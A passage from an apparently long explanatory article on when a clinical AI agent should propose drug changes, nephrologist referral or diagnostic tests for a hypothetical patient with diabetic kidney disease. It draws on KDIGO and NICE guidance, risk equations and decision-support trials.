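| A new statin | Yes | Now |
| Lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg | Yes | Two to four weeks later, or now if the SGLT2 inhibitor is delayed |
| Finerenone 10 mg | Not yet | After the highest tolerated lisinopril dose, if potassium allows |

Doctors could reasonably disagree about the order. KDIGO (2026), in slides on the draft diabetes guideline, supports starting several treatments together if their side effects don't overlap or if studies suggest that doing so is safe. The side effects of lisinopril and SGLT2 inhibitors overlap, as both lower blood pressure and can cause an early dip in eGFR. If she changed both on the same day and then felt faint, nobody would know which change had caused it.

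*Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Samal, Kilgallon et al., 2024) states that doctors should preferably reach the highest tolerated ACE inhibitor dose before adding an SGLT2 inhibitor. KDIGO's recommendation has no such condition. Raising lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg and then 40 mg, with a blood test after each step, takes at least four to eight weeks, and much longer in most clinics. That is a long time to delay a drug with a 1A recommendation, so there is a stronger case for starting the SGLT2 inhibitor first. If the patient's insurer takes a month to approve it, the doctor can raise the lisinopril dose in the meantime.

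### What her record may hide

All of these proposals assume that the record is complete. Suppose the patient takes ibuprofen every day but buys it without a prescription, so it isn't on her medication list. Ibuprofen can reduce kidney function and raise blood pressure and potassium, so it could explain much of what the agent is trying to treat. The best proposal would then be to stop the ibuprofen and repeat the tests. KDIGO advises clinicians to review over-the-counter and herbal products in people with CKD, and an agent that finds none in the record should ask about them.

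Past intolerance can change which drug a patient needs. Her medication list might show 10 mg of lisinopril, with no sign that another clinic tried 20 mg two years ago and she fainted. In that case, 10 mg is her highest tolerated dose, so increasing it would be a mistake, and finerenone, which would otherwise seem premature, might be appropriate. The highest tolerated dose is a judgement, and few records have a field for it.

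If her doctor raised the lisinopril from 5 mg to 10 mg last week, the blood pressure of 142 and the potassium of 4.7 do not yet show the full effect of the new dose. The agent needs the date she started taking that dose. The prescription date is only an approximation, because some patients collect their medicines late or not at all.

Cost matters for the same reason. If a patient can't afford an SGLT2 inhibitor, it will be on her medication list but won't protect her kidneys, because she isn't taking it. Worse, the agent may wrongly conclude that her disease is progressing despite the drug and propose another one.

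### Fixed safety rules

Thongprayoon and colleagues give two examples of fixed safety rules. The agent must not prescribe potassium if the patient's level exceeds 5.5 mEq/L (5.5 mmol/L), or order nephrotoxins (substances that can damage the kidneys) if eGFR is below 30. They want ordinary code to enforce such limits because a language model may recognise a high potassium level and still suggest the wrong treatment.

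The wording of a safety rule in code can determine whether an order goes through when a lab result is missing. If the rule is "block the order if potassium is above 5.5" and nobody has measured the patient's potassium, the condition isn't true and the order may go through. "Allow the order only if a recent potassium result is 5.5 or lower" would block it. The potassium rule also covers too few drugs. At a level of 5.6, it would stop potassium tablets but not a lisinopril increase or a first dose of finerenone, both of which can raise potassium further.

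The nephrotoxin rule, by contrast, could block appropriate treatment. Some lists of nephrotoxic drugs include ACE inhibitors, because these drugs can reduce kidney function in the short term. With such a list, the rule would stop the agent from preparing a lisinopril order once eGFR fell below 30, although KDIGO advises continuing the drug below that level. KDIGO accepts a creatinine rise of up to 30% before the treatment is reconsidered. By the formula above, a 30% rise would take the invented patient's eGFR from 41 to just under 30, so the rule could take her off lisinopril because of an expected effect of raising the dose. It could also block an antibiotic needed for a life-threatening infection. KDIGO advises weighing the benefits of nephrotoxic drugs against their harms, which a ban doesn't allow.

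A better version would name each drug, set a limit for each, and allow three outcomes: proceed to a draft, send to a clinician with a warning, or block. A block suits orders that are almost never right, and potassium tablets for a patient whose potassium is already 5.6 come close to that. The block should apply to the agent but not to the doctor, who may know that the blood sample was faulty. The agent should also tell the clinician when a rule has blocked something, because otherwise an appropriate treatment can be dropped without anyone knowing that the agent considered it.

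### What happened when software proposed kidney drugs

The trial by Samal and colleagues is the closest test of the lisinopril proposal, though it used a conventional pop-up alert with no language model. The researchers randomised 174 primary care clinicians or two-person teams, in 15 practices of a Boston network, to see the alert or to provide usual care. Their 2,026 patients had CKD, a high blood pressure reading at the visit and at least one other high reading in the previous two years. In the usual care group, the alert ran without being displayed so that the researchers could identify comparable patients.

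The alert proposed the next dose on a dose ladder, such as 10 mg of lisinopril for a patient taking 5 mg. It preselected the drug order and a basic blood test, and clinicians could add a nephrology consultation. Clinicians who declined the orders had to give a reason.

After 180 days, average systolic blood pressure had fallen by 14.6 mmHg in the alert group and 11.7 mmHg in the usual care group. Most of the fall in both groups may reflect the selection of patients with unusually high readings, so the relevant figure is the 2.9 mmHg difference between the groups. Blood pressure was controlled (below 140/90) in 50.4% of the alert group and 47.1% of the usual care group, which was not a significant difference. The alert clearly affected prescribing, with 24.8% of its patients receiving an order for an ACE inhibitor or one of two other types of blood pressure drug, compared with 10.0% in usual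 care. The trial can't show whether the patients' kidneys benefited, because clinicians ordered a follow-up eGFR for only 68% of patients and a urine albumin test for 11%.

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* that clinicians overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts they saw and postponed 14.6%. Even when they placed the proposed order, they often didn't sign it. They signed 33% of the orders they placed for a new ACE inhibitor, but only 12% of those for a higher dose. They placed an order for the blood test in 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed order.

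The most common reason was that the clinician would repeat the blood pressure measurement (22.7% of alerts). The alert appeared when the clinician opened the chart, often before speaking to the patient, and one clinician complained that it stopped the visit from starting. Others mentioned past angioedema, a previous kidney injury, earlier high potassium and excellent readings at home. The software checked for a recorded ACE inhibitor allergy and suggested losartan, a different type of drug, for those patients, so the angioedema was presumably missing from the field it checked.

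Selecting orders in advance also carried a risk. In four cases, a clinician appears to have signed a drug order by mistake. One was discovered because a patient found losartan on a visit summary and said they had never taken it.

Clinicians in the alert group were more likely to take a recommended action (49.9% against 34.6%), even though they signed few orders inside the alert, so the reminder may have influenced them more than the prepared order did. The trial can't separate the two effects, and Samal and colleagues accept that simply telling doctors about the CKD and high blood pressure might have produced the difference.

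A newer trial, reported in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care* (Zheng, Hui and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. It randomised 30 Beijing primary care centres with 3,390 CKD patients. Both groups received training in kidney care, and one also received decision support software. Over six months, SGLT2 inhibitor use rose from 15.2% to 24.3% with the software and from 13.8% to 22.1% without it. Use of ACE inhibitors and related drugs rose by about 15 percentage points in each group. The software added no significant benefit on either measure.

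Doctors had to click to see the suggestions for starting these drugs, whereas warnings about unsafe drugs appeared automatically. Prescribing of the unsafe drugs did differ between the groups. Among patients with an eGFR below 45, 16.3% of the software group took metformin, compared with 24.2% of the control group. Among those with an eGFR below 60, 5.2% of the software group took anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, compared with 8.3% of the control group. These were not among the trial's main measures, so they need confirmation. The metformin result also isn't clearly an improvement, because it counts users regardless of dose. The hypothetical patient, whose eGFR is 41, needs half her current metformin dose. If a warning led her doctor to stop the drug entirely, this statistic would improve but her blood glucose would get worse.

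In interviews, doctors rated the drug safety warnings as the most useful feature. They hesitated to start kidney-protecting drugs, which take years to show benefits but can cause low blood pressure or a fall in kidney function within weeks. An agent that follows the patient could help by arranging the blood test and reporting the result, but better wording of the original suggestion probably wouldn't help.

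### How often do language models get medication wrong?

The answer depends on whether the count includes omissions. The invented patient needs four changes over the coming weeks: less metformin, more lisinopril, an SGLT2 inhibitor and a statin. Suppose one agent proposes only the SGLT2 inhibitor, at the correct dose. None of its proposals is wrong, but it has missed three of the four changes she needs. A second agent proposes all four and also finerenone, too early. One in five of its proposals is wrong, and it has missed nothing. A test that counts only wrong drugs and doses would rank the first agent higher, although the second serves her better if a clinician catches the finerenone. (Clinicians may find it easier to reject a wrong proposal than to notice one that never arrived.)

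Published results mostly don't measure whether an agent can tell when to propose a medication change. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a conversational system called AMIE planned treatment over several simulated visits. It also outperformed primary care doctors on the harder questions in RxQA, a test of medication knowledge that draws on US and British national formularies. But a test question about a drug contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a patient's record may omit relevant facts, such as ibuprofen use.

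The other study, of the prescribing agent MIRA, found three cases of therapeutic duplication, in which a patient receives two drugs for the same purpose, although the evaluators considered all three clinically reasonable. The safety check covered only some of MIRA's outputs and looked only for predefined problems. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues give no rate of missed treatments for either system. PhysicianBench did penalise omissions, but it reports whether whole tasks succeeded, not how many medication changes a model missed.

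A hospital that wants a usable error rate will have to measure one. It could take a few hundred of its own patients, have clinicians list the medication changes each one needs, and compare the lists with the agent's proposals. The clinicians should agree beforehand on how to score differences in timing, such as whether to start lisinopril or the SGLT2 inhibitor first, so that they don't count reasonable disagreements as errors.

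### What a pharmacist adds

A prescriber mainly asks whether the treatment suits the disease. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues note that an order can follow the guideline and still fail because the drug is unavailable, unaffordable, a duplicate, badly timed or impossible for the patient to take. A pharmacist is often better placed to notice these problems. For the invented patient, a pharmacist could check whether she collects her lisinopril, ask what she takes for her knee, and check that the old metformin prescription ends when the new one starts.

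Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues require a two-person check for new treatments as well as dose adjustments. The reviewers should know what data the agent used and what was missing, and must have the authority to reject the proposal. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues present this as their own model, not a validated standard, and their editorial includes no trial of pharmacist review.

The work of reviewing proposals is easy to underestimate. Assuming ten minutes per review, the 1,243 alerts in the Boston trial would take a pharmacist about 207 hours, or five working weeks over a year. That is manageable for a single type of alert in a network of 15 practices. An agent that made five proposals for each patient could require several times as many hours, which might have to come from dispensing or other clinical work. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues therefore want hospitals to assess this workload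 before they introduce the software. They also want pharmacists to be able to suspend an agent's function when safety concerns emerge, which would save them from correcting the same faulty rule for each patient.

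## When should an agent propose referral to a nephrologist?

Referral can be the right proposal even when the agent has no treatment to suggest, because its purpose is to get another doctor's judgement. The agent should propose it when the patient meets an agreed criterion, her results show more than a passing fluctuation, and a specialist could add something that her own doctor can't. Guidelines cover the criteria in detail, but contain much less about what the specialist will add.

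KDIGO's 2024 guideline lists the circumstances for referral. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, has its own list, which NHS North East London's *vCKD Referral criteria* (2026) restates for local doctors. The table compares the main criteria. Haematuria means blood in the urine.

| Criterion | KDIGO 2024 | NICE | The invented patient |
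|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR level | Below 30 | No fixed level since 2021 | 41: no |
| Sustained fall in eGFR | More than 20%, or more than 30% after starting a drug that alters blood flow in the kidney | At least 25% with a change of eGFR category within 12 months, or at least 15 mL/min/1.73 m² a year | 21% in 14 months: KDIGO yes, if it lasts; NICE no |
| Albuminuria with haematuria | At least 300 mg/g | More than 30 mg/mmol (about 265 mg/g) | 380 mg/g, but no test for blood |
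| Albuminuria alone | At least 700 mg/g | At least 70 mg/mmol (about 620 mg/g), unless diabetes is the known cause and treatment is already appropriate | No |
| Five-year risk of kidney failure | Above 3% to 5% | Above 5% | 5.3% or 6.4%: yes |
| High blood pressure | Uncontrolled on four or more drugs | Uncontrolled on four or more drugs | One drug: no |

Both lists also include suspected inherited kidney disease, and KDIGO adds persistent potassium abnormalities, among other complications.

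The invented patient qualifies under KDIGO through her predicted risk and perhaps through the fall in her eGFR. Under NICE she qualifies only through her predicted risk, and only narrowly. Her albumin-to-creatinine ratio of 380 mg/g would have been enough under an older version of the KDIGO rule. *Albuminuria testing and nephrology care among insured US adults* gives that version as an eGFR below 30 or a ratio of at least 300 mg/g, with no mention of haematuria.

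NICE also tells doctors to consider the patient's wishes and other illnesses before referring. An agent can read a list of diagnoses, but the record may not mention that a patient looks after her husband and can't easily travel to a hospital. This is a good reason to have a clinician approve the referral, even though an unnecessary appointment rarely causes serious harm.

### A fall of 21%

Her eGFR has fallen from 52 to 41, or 21%. If the latest result had been 42, the fall would have been 19%, below KDIGO's 20% threshold. A fall so close to normal variation is weak evidence by itself. KDIGO's criterion is a sustained fall, so the agent needs a repeat test before it cites the fall as a reason for referral.

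The interpretation changes if she has recently started an ACE inhibitor or an SGLT2 inhibitor, because these drugs cause an early dip in eGFR by lowering the pressure inside the kidney's filters, not by damaging the kidney. If her doctor had started such a drug three weeks before the latest test, KDIGO's 30% limit would apply. She would cross it only below an eGFR of 36.4, so the fall to 41 would not be a reason for referral. If she had started the drug ten months ago, it would be a much weaker reason to discount the fall, because the early dip should have settled by then.

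The same problem arises once her doctor approves the treatments the agent proposed. If an SGLT2 inhibitor takes her eGFR from 41 to 36, that is a 12% fall from the value before treatment, but a 31% fall from the reading of 52. An agent that used the older baseline would propose a referral because of an expected drug effect. But an agent that reset the baseline with every new drug could miss a slow decline. Falls from 52 to 41, then to 35, then to 30 are each below the limit, but together they amount to 42%. The agent should compare each result with both the last stable value before the drug and the long-term trend.

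### The Kidney Failure Risk Equation

Navdeep Tangri and colleagues published the four-variable Kidney Failure Risk Equation in 2011 and recalibrated it in 2016. It estimates the probability that a person with CKD will need dialysis or a transplant, using age, sex, eGFR and the albumin-to-creatinine ratio (ACR). The five-year version is

risk = 1 − S^exp(L)

L = −0.2201 × (age/10 − 7.036) + 0.2467 × (male − 0.5642) − 0.5567 × (eGFR/5 − 7.222) + 0.4510 × (ln ACR − 5.137)

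"Male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and ln is the natural logarithm of the ACR in mg/g. The subtracted numbers correspond to a reference patient aged about 70 with an eGFR of 36 and an ACR of 170. S is that patient's chance of avoiding kidney failure for five years, which is 0.9240 in North America and 0.9365 elsewhere.

For the invented patient, the four terms are:

- **Age 64:** +0.140
- **Female:** −0.139
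- **eGFR 41:** −0.544
- **ACR 380:** +0.362

The terms add up to −0.181, and exp(−0.181) is 0.834. Her risk is therefore 1 − 0.9240^0.834, or 6.4%, with the North American baseline, and 5.3% with the non-North American one. If her eGFR were 52 and everything else were unchanged, the North American figure would be 1.9%.

Small changes can bring her risk back below 5%. If her eGFR were 45, a difference well within normal variation, her risk would be 4.1% or 3.4%. If treatment halved her ACR to 190, it would be 4.7% or 3.9%. A baseline value of S above about 0.940 would also put her below 5%, without any change in her kidneys. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* aimed to validate the equation in Swedish primary care and recalibrate it if necessary. The agent should use the version that its own health system has checked, and name that version in the proposal.

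A mistake in units is easy to make and can badly distort the calculated risk. British laboratories report ACR in mg/mmol, so her result would appear as 43. If the software entered 43 into an equation that expects mg/g, it would calculate a risk of 2.4% instead of 6.4% and would not propose referral. Nobody would see an error message, because 43 is also a plausible result in mg/g.

A risk threshold and an eGFR threshold also select different people. A woman of 80 with an eGFR of 28 and an ACR of 10 mg/g meets KDIGO's criteria for referral because her eGFR is below 30, but her predicted risk is only 3.8% or 3.1%, below the 5% criterion. *Potential impact of NICE guidelines on referrals from primary care to nephrology* reports that 361 people in SAIL, a database of Welsh health records, fell below an eGFR of 30 in 2019 without rapid decline or heavy albuminuria. NICE's 2021 guideline no longer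 makes such patients automatically eligible for referral.

The equation has no term for treatment and doesn't account for patients who die of something else before their kidneys fail. Diabetes on the Net warns that these omissions may lead to over-referral and to undertreatment of heart disease, and suggests using the equation alongside KDpredict, a calculator that also estimates the risk of death. The warning is plausible for older patients. Participants in a Pennsylvania trial described below were 74 years old on average, and 17% died, while about 8% reached kidney failure or lost at least 40% of their eGFR.

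### Visit, written advice or urgent call

When an agent proposes a referral, it also has to propose either an outpatient visit or an electronic consultation. Patients often wait weeks or months for an outpatient visit, which suits those who need an examination, a discussion about a kidney biopsy or preparation for dialysis. In an electronic consultation, a nephrologist reads the patient's record and sends written advice to the patient's own doctor. This is quicker and involves no travel costs for the patient, but the nephrologist sees only the record, which may omit medicines bought without a prescription.

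An urgent inpatient consultation is for a hospital patient whose kidneys are failing or may soon fail. A nephrologist comes to the bedside within hours, so approval can't wait overnight. Patients outside hospital can also need urgent help. For example, if the invented patient's eGFR had still been 52 last week, a routine appointment would be far too slow. Her creatinine would have risen by only about 22%. One definition of AKI is a 50% rise within a week, so software that checked only that definition would not flag her case.

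With her actual record, an electronic consultation looks like the best proposal, if her health system offers it. The agent could ask whether diabetes is enough to explain the decline, and attach the two eGFR results, the ACR and the result of the missing test for blood in the urine. Her doctor can start the overdue treatments in the meantime, because KDIGO advises clinicians to consider treatment at the first abnormal result if CKD is likely. Blood in the urine or a further sustained fall in eGFR would justify a nephrology visit. If no electronic service exists, a routine outpatient referral is reasonable under KDIGO, though treating her for three months and then recalculating the risk would also be defensible. Treating first depends on someone remembering to recalculate the risk, which an agent should do well.

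### Who waits when the threshold falls

Late referral can do serious harm. Patients who first see a nephrologist shortly before dialysis have little time to choose between treatments or to have surgery that prepares a blood vessel for dialysis. *Referral criteria for chronic kidney disease* cites evidence that referral more than one to six months before dialysis reduces deaths and hospital stays. *Analysis of Specialty Nephrology Care Among Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease* also links early referral to longer survival. Much of this evidence is observational, and people whose kidneys fail suddenly are referred late and are also more likely to die, so referring a given patient earlier may help less than the evidence suggests.

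Referring too many people harms other patients, because specialist appointments are limited. The Stockholm study notes that minor changes in criteria can greatly affect referral numbers and waiting times, and that many referred patients have a low risk of kidney failure. According to the analysis of specialty nephrology care, strictly applying KDIGO's earlier criteria would probably have produced far more referrals than a large specialist hospital could handle.

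In the Pennsylvania trial, 752 patients had a five-year risk of at least 4%, and 927 had a risk of at least 3% (Jhamb, Weltman and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Health Record Population Health Management for Chronic Kidney Disease Care*). Lowering the referral threshold from 4% to 3% would therefore add 175 referrals, an increase of 23%.

A clinic with 15 new-patient appointments a week, or 780 a year, could see all 752 patients within the year. With 927 referrals, 147 people would still be waiting at the end of the year, a queue of about ten weeks. Unless the clinic sorts referrals by risk, a patient with a 20% risk of kidney failure within five years waits as long as one with a 3% risk. At an average risk of 3.5%, about six of the 175 extra patients would reach kidney failure in that time.

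The real increase would probably be larger, because the trial selected patients for high risk, mostly with a 4% cutoff, and so would have excluded many people between 3% and 4%. The number of patients with a risk of at least 4% also depended on the eGFR equation. It was 914 at screening, but 752 when the researchers recalculated the baseline with a newer equation.

An agent that searches every record continuously will find patients whom a busy doctor would have missed. Some clinics can keep up with demand only because those patients are missed. Before setting a referral threshold, a hospital should run the agent silently for a few weeks and count the referrals it would have proposed. The hospital could then send lower-risk patients to electronic consultation and reserve visits for people who need them.

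### When an algorithm calls the nephrologist

Two randomised trials tested whether early specialist advice helps patients in hospital. Both used software to start the process, but neither used a clinical AI agent.

*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 180 patients at the University of Chicago who did not appear to have AKI yet but had a raised risk according to ESTOP-AKI, a machine-learning score that updates as new laboratory results and vital signs arrive. Half received usual care. For the other half, a nephrologist saw the patient and spoke with the treating team within six hours, advising on fluids, blood flow to the kidneys, medication, electrolytes, nutrition and further tests.

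Early consultation did not prevent kidney injury. The main measure was the largest change in creatinine over seven days, which averaged a rise of 0.04 mg/dL with early consultation and a fall of 0.03 mg/dL with usual care (P = 0.30). AKI developed in 42% of the consultation group and 36% of the usual care group, and moderate or severe AKI in 19% and 13%. Eight patients in the consultation group and six in the usual care group died in hospital. None of these differences was statistically significant.

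The trial was small, but the standard error around its main result makes an average benefit of more than about 0.06 mg/dL unlikely. By comparison, the usual minimum rise for diagnosing AKI is 0.3 mg/dL. The trial provides much less evidence about rare outcomes such as dialysis, which only five patients needed.

The Kidney Action Team trial was much larger and began after AKI had appeared. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, previous alert trials had led the researchers to think that AKI has too many causes for one standard warning. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 4,003 patients in seven US hospitals. Software alerted a doctor and a pharmacist, who wrote recommendations for each patient within an hour. The researchers then randomly assigned whether the treating team would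 see them.

Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of patients whose teams saw the note and 18.4% of patients whose teams didn't. The 1.4-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 points better to 3.8 points worse with the note.

The team wrote recommendations for every patient but delivered only some of them, so the trial also measured what doctors would have done anyway. Within 24 hours, doctors carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they received and 24.3% of those they never saw. The notes therefore caused about 690 extra actions among some 2,000 patients, or roughly one for every three patients. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, each extra action would have had only about a 3% chance of preventing a bad outcome, assuming the notes had no other effect.

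### Electronic consultation for a whole population

Chronic disease allows more time for advice to work. Jhamb and colleagues randomised 101 primary care practices in western Pennsylvania that had 1,596 high-risk CKD patients who weren't seeing a nephrologist. A dashboard identified the patients, and the intervention practices received electronic consultations that no doctor had requested. Pharmacists also reviewed medicines, and nurses offered education. The advice reached the doctor's inbox within a week of the patient's next appointment, and a reminder appeared during the visit.

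The programme used little nephrologist time. Trained clinicians who were not nephrologists reviewed the records and drafted the plans, and a nephrologist supervised them and discussed the cases. More than 97% of patients in the intervention group received a consultation, and most received more than one. About a quarter of the patients in each group saw a nephrologist, so the written advice had little effect on visits.

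Over a median of 17 months, 7.6% of the intervention group and 8.6% of the control group reached kidney failure or lost at least 40% of their eGFR. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the groups' rates of these outcomes, was 0.96. The confidence interval was 0.67 to 1.38, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. But patients in the intervention group spent 21% more days on an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug (197 days a year, compared with 163). Few patients took SGLT2 inhibitors at the start, and the evidence and guidelines for these drugs changed during the trial.

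Hands-on help for practices may matter more than written advice. *Effect of 2 Clinical Decision Support Strategies on Chronic Kidney Disease Outcomes* (Carroll, Pulver and colleagues, 2018) compared decision support alone with decision support plus hands-on help. Patients lost 0.95 mL/min/1.73 m² of eGFR a year with decision support alone, and 0.01 with the added help. But Jhamb and colleagues point out that many participants dropped out, that no group received usual care, and that the approach needed an on-site coordinator. *Population Health Management for Improving Kidney Health Outcomes* describes an earlier Pittsburgh trial in which decision support failed to increase either albuminuria tests or nephrology referrals.

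### Did the prediction, the advice or its uptake fail?

The prediction mostly worked in the Chicago trial. Churpek and colleagues expected 12% of the patients to develop moderate or severe AKI, and 16% did. Identifying patients before the injury was harder. The researchers later found that 22 of the 180 patients had probably had AKI on admission, but missing or misleading baseline results had concealed it. Even when a score is accurate, a nephrologist may not be able to change the outcome. For example, a patient may be at high risk because of a severe infection that the treating team is already treating as well as anyone could.

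Treating teams fully followed only 48% of the early consultants' recommendations and ignored 44%. They followed advice about drugs that support blood pressure (10 of 13 recommendations) much more often than advice to stop a medicine (19 of 56) or change a dose (10 of 32). Jay Koyner, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times (*Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury*, 2026) that there were many missed opportunities to provide good care. However, the trial recorded only whether teams followed the advice and not whether it was right, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

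The strongest evidence that the right care can help comes from BigpAK-2, a trial that Churpek and colleagues discuss. It enrolled 1,180 surgical patients whose urine contained a marker of kidney stress. With a standard set of protective measures, 14.4% developed moderate or severe AKI, compared with 22.3% under usual care. Staff delivered the full set to only 47% of the intervention group, about the same as Chicago's 48%, but to just 5% of the usual care group. The gap between groups was therefore 42 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points in the Kidney Action Team trial. The comparison is rough, since the patients and measures differed, but it suggests that several of these consultation trials changed care too little to test the advice properly.

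Low uptake therefore looks like the clearest failure, though doubts about the advice are nearly as strong. The Kidney Action Team's result is consistent with only a modest average benefit per extra action, so doubling the number of actions would not necessarily change the outcome. Aklilu told HCPLive that the team plans to study particular types of injury and patients at high risk of severe injury, which would help show where specialist advice matters.

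These trials also differ from the roadmap's arrangement in that the treating doctor did not have to approve the consultation. In Chicago, teams in the usual care group asked for consultations themselves and fully followed 68% of the advice on drugs and fluids, compared with 41% for the early consultations. The 68% is based on only 22 recommendations for seven patients, who already had kidney injury or another clear problem, so the urgency may explain the difference. Still, doctors may take more interest in advice they agreed to seek. Approval might therefore improve uptake as well as prevent unnecessary referrals. A trial could test this by comparing automatic consultations with ones that the treating doctor approves.

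An agent could also follow up on the nephrologist's advice. The Chicago nephrologists' recommendations did not enter the record as orders, so someone had to translate them into prescriptions and tests. An agent could draft an order for each recommendation, ask the treating doctor to accept or decline it, and send the reason for any refusal back to the nephrologist. Preparing orders was not enough in the Boston blood pressure trial, where clinicians left most of them unsigned. Sending back the reason may be more useful than drafting the order, because a nephrologist who learns that the patient needs the drug for another illness can suggest an alternative.

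## When should an agent propose a diagnostic test?

Whether the invented patient should see a nephrologist depends partly on a urine test for blood, which nobody has done. An agent should propose a test like this if a plausible result would change what her doctor does next, and if the benefit of that change outweighs the trouble a misleading result could cause. Thongprayoon and colleagues' roadmap instead lets an agent identify missing tests automatically, but requires a clinician to confirm any suggestion of additional tests.

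The distinction between a missing test and an additional one depends on who decided the test was needed. If the test was due under a guideline or hospital protocol, or the patient's own doctor asked for it, and it hasn't been done, the agent has found a gap in someone else's plan. Otherwise the agent is making a new clinical judgement. The distinction is workable but easy to abuse, because a vendor could turn any additional test into a missing one by adding it to the schedule its software checks.

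### Four cases

Suppose a doctor raised a patient's lisinopril to 20 mg six weeks ago and she has had no blood test since. KDIGO advises checking potassium and creatinine within two to four weeks, so the test is overdue. The agent may point this out on its own, but the roadmap doesn't explicitly allow it to send the order to the laboratory, and HF-IA also calls for a clinician's confirmation here. The simplest solution is to include the blood test in the same draft as the dose increase, so the doctor approves both together. If the patient then misses the test, the agent only has to remind her about an existing order.

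A repeat creatinine test is harder to classify because it uses the same kind of blood sample as the routine test, at the same price, and differs only in its purpose. In its monitoring table, KDIGO suggests about three kidney tests a year for someone with her results, so her next one isn't due for four months. But the fall in her eGFR counts towards referral only if it lasts, and checking that within two weeks requires an additional test.

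Cystatin C is another blood marker from which laboratories can estimate kidney function. Creatinine comes largely from muscle, so a patient who has lost muscle can appear to have healthier kidneys than she does. Cystatin C depends much less on muscle, although thyroid disease, steroids and inflammation can distort it. KDIGO recommends using both markers together where cystatin C is available. An agent that applied this literally would flag cystatin C as missing for most kidney patients and could propose thousands of tests as soon as it was deployed. It makes more sense for the agent to treat cystatin C as an additional test and propose it when a treatment decision depends on a more accurate eGFR.

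Contrast CT scans and kidney biopsies are not part of any testing schedule. A contrast CT scan uses an injected iodine dye, which can cause an allergic reaction and carries a small risk of kidney damage at an eGFR of 41. Under the US metformin label, doctors should also stop the drug at or before such a scan in anyone with an eGFR between 30 and 60, then recheck kidney function 48 hours later. A contrast scan for this patient therefore also requires a medication change and another blood test. In a biopsy, a doctor takes a sample of the kidney with a needle, and roughly one or two patients in a hundred bleed enough to need a transfusion.

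### Several risk classes under one name

These tests differ too much to share one level of control.

| Test | Direct risk | What a misleading result could cause | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium and creatinine after a dose change | Very small | Stopping a useful drug | Approval together with the dose change, or a standing protocol |
| Early repeat creatinine | Very small | An unnecessary referral, or false reassurance | Approval of a prepared draft |
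| Cystatin C | Very small | The wrong drug dose | Approval of a draft that names the decision at stake |
| Contrast scan | Allergic reaction; possible kidney damage | Further scans and procedures | A clinician starts the order |
| Kidney biopsy | Bleeding | Treatment for the wrong disease | A nephrologist starts the order |

The last two fit better in the roadmap's top tier, where the decision starts with a clinician, because one-click approval is a poor safeguard for a kidney biopsy.

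Hospitals already divide tests in a similar way for nurses. Under a standing protocol, doctors authorize nurses in advance to order certain tests for patients who meet written criteria. A triage nurse can order an ECG for someone with chest pain before a doctor arrives, and a clinic nurse can send a patient with diabetes for an overdue HbA1c. These protocols typically cover routine blood and urine tests and leave out biopsies and most contrast scans. They also name the doctor responsible for the results.

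A protocol that is safe for nurses may be less safe for an agent. A nurse talks to the patient and may learn that another hospital took blood yesterday. Nurses also order tests for one patient at a time, while an agent following a badly written rule could order them for 4,000 people overnight. A protocol for agents would need a daily limit on orders and enough staff to read the results. It would also be delegation, not clinician approval as Liu and Liu define it.

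### How a test causes harm without touching treatment

Taking blood rarely injures anyone. Most of the harm comes from what people do with the result, and false positives are the clearest example. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of them have the disease:

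- **With the disease (50 people):** 45 test positive and 5 test negative.
- **Without the disease (950 people):** 95 test positive and 855 test negative.

Only 45 of the 140 positive results (32%) are true. That share would be 69% if 20% of the people had the disease and 8% if 1% had it. Doctors mostly test people who already seem likely to be ill. An agent that searches every record may propose the same test for people at much lower risk, so a larger share of its positive results will be false.

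Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. A second test of those 140 people would leave about 40 true positives and 10 false ones, so about 81% of the positive results would be true, but it would miss four or five real cases. Errors in potassium tests are often independent. Blood cells can burst in the sample tube and release potassium, and a fresh sample usually corrects the error. But low muscle mass distorts creatinine in the same way every time, so a third or fourth creatinine test would add little, whereas a cystatin C test might resolve the uncertainty.

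Large panels of tests make false alarms more common. Laboratories usually set normal ranges so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside them. If an agent orders 20 independent tests for a healthy person, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Scans can also produce incidental findings, such as when a CT scan of the kidneys shows a lump on one of the adrenal glands just above them. Most such lumps are harmless, but ruling out the dangerous ones can take more scans, hormone tests and occasionally surgery. The patient bears some of the expense, misses work and worries, even if her treatment never changes.

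Waiting for a result can hurt her too. If her doctor waits three weeks for a cystatin C result before reducing her metformin, she spends those weeks on about twice the recommended dose.

### Tests for the invented patient

| Test | Missing or additional? | Results that would change her care |
|---|---|---|
| Urine test for blood | Missing, if the hospital's referral checklist includes it | Persistent blood would meet both the KDIGO and the NICE referral criteria |
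| HbA1c | Missing | A high result would mean she needs another diabetes drug when the metformin is halved |
| Repeat creatinine and potassium within two weeks | Additional | An eGFR still at 41 or below would support referral; one below 30 would stop the metformin; high potassium would delay the lisinopril increase |
| Cystatin C | Additional | A combined eGFR well above 45 would weaken the case for halving the metformin |
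| Repeat albumin-to-creatinine ratio | Additional now, due again after treatment | A ratio near 190 would bring her predicted risk below 5% |

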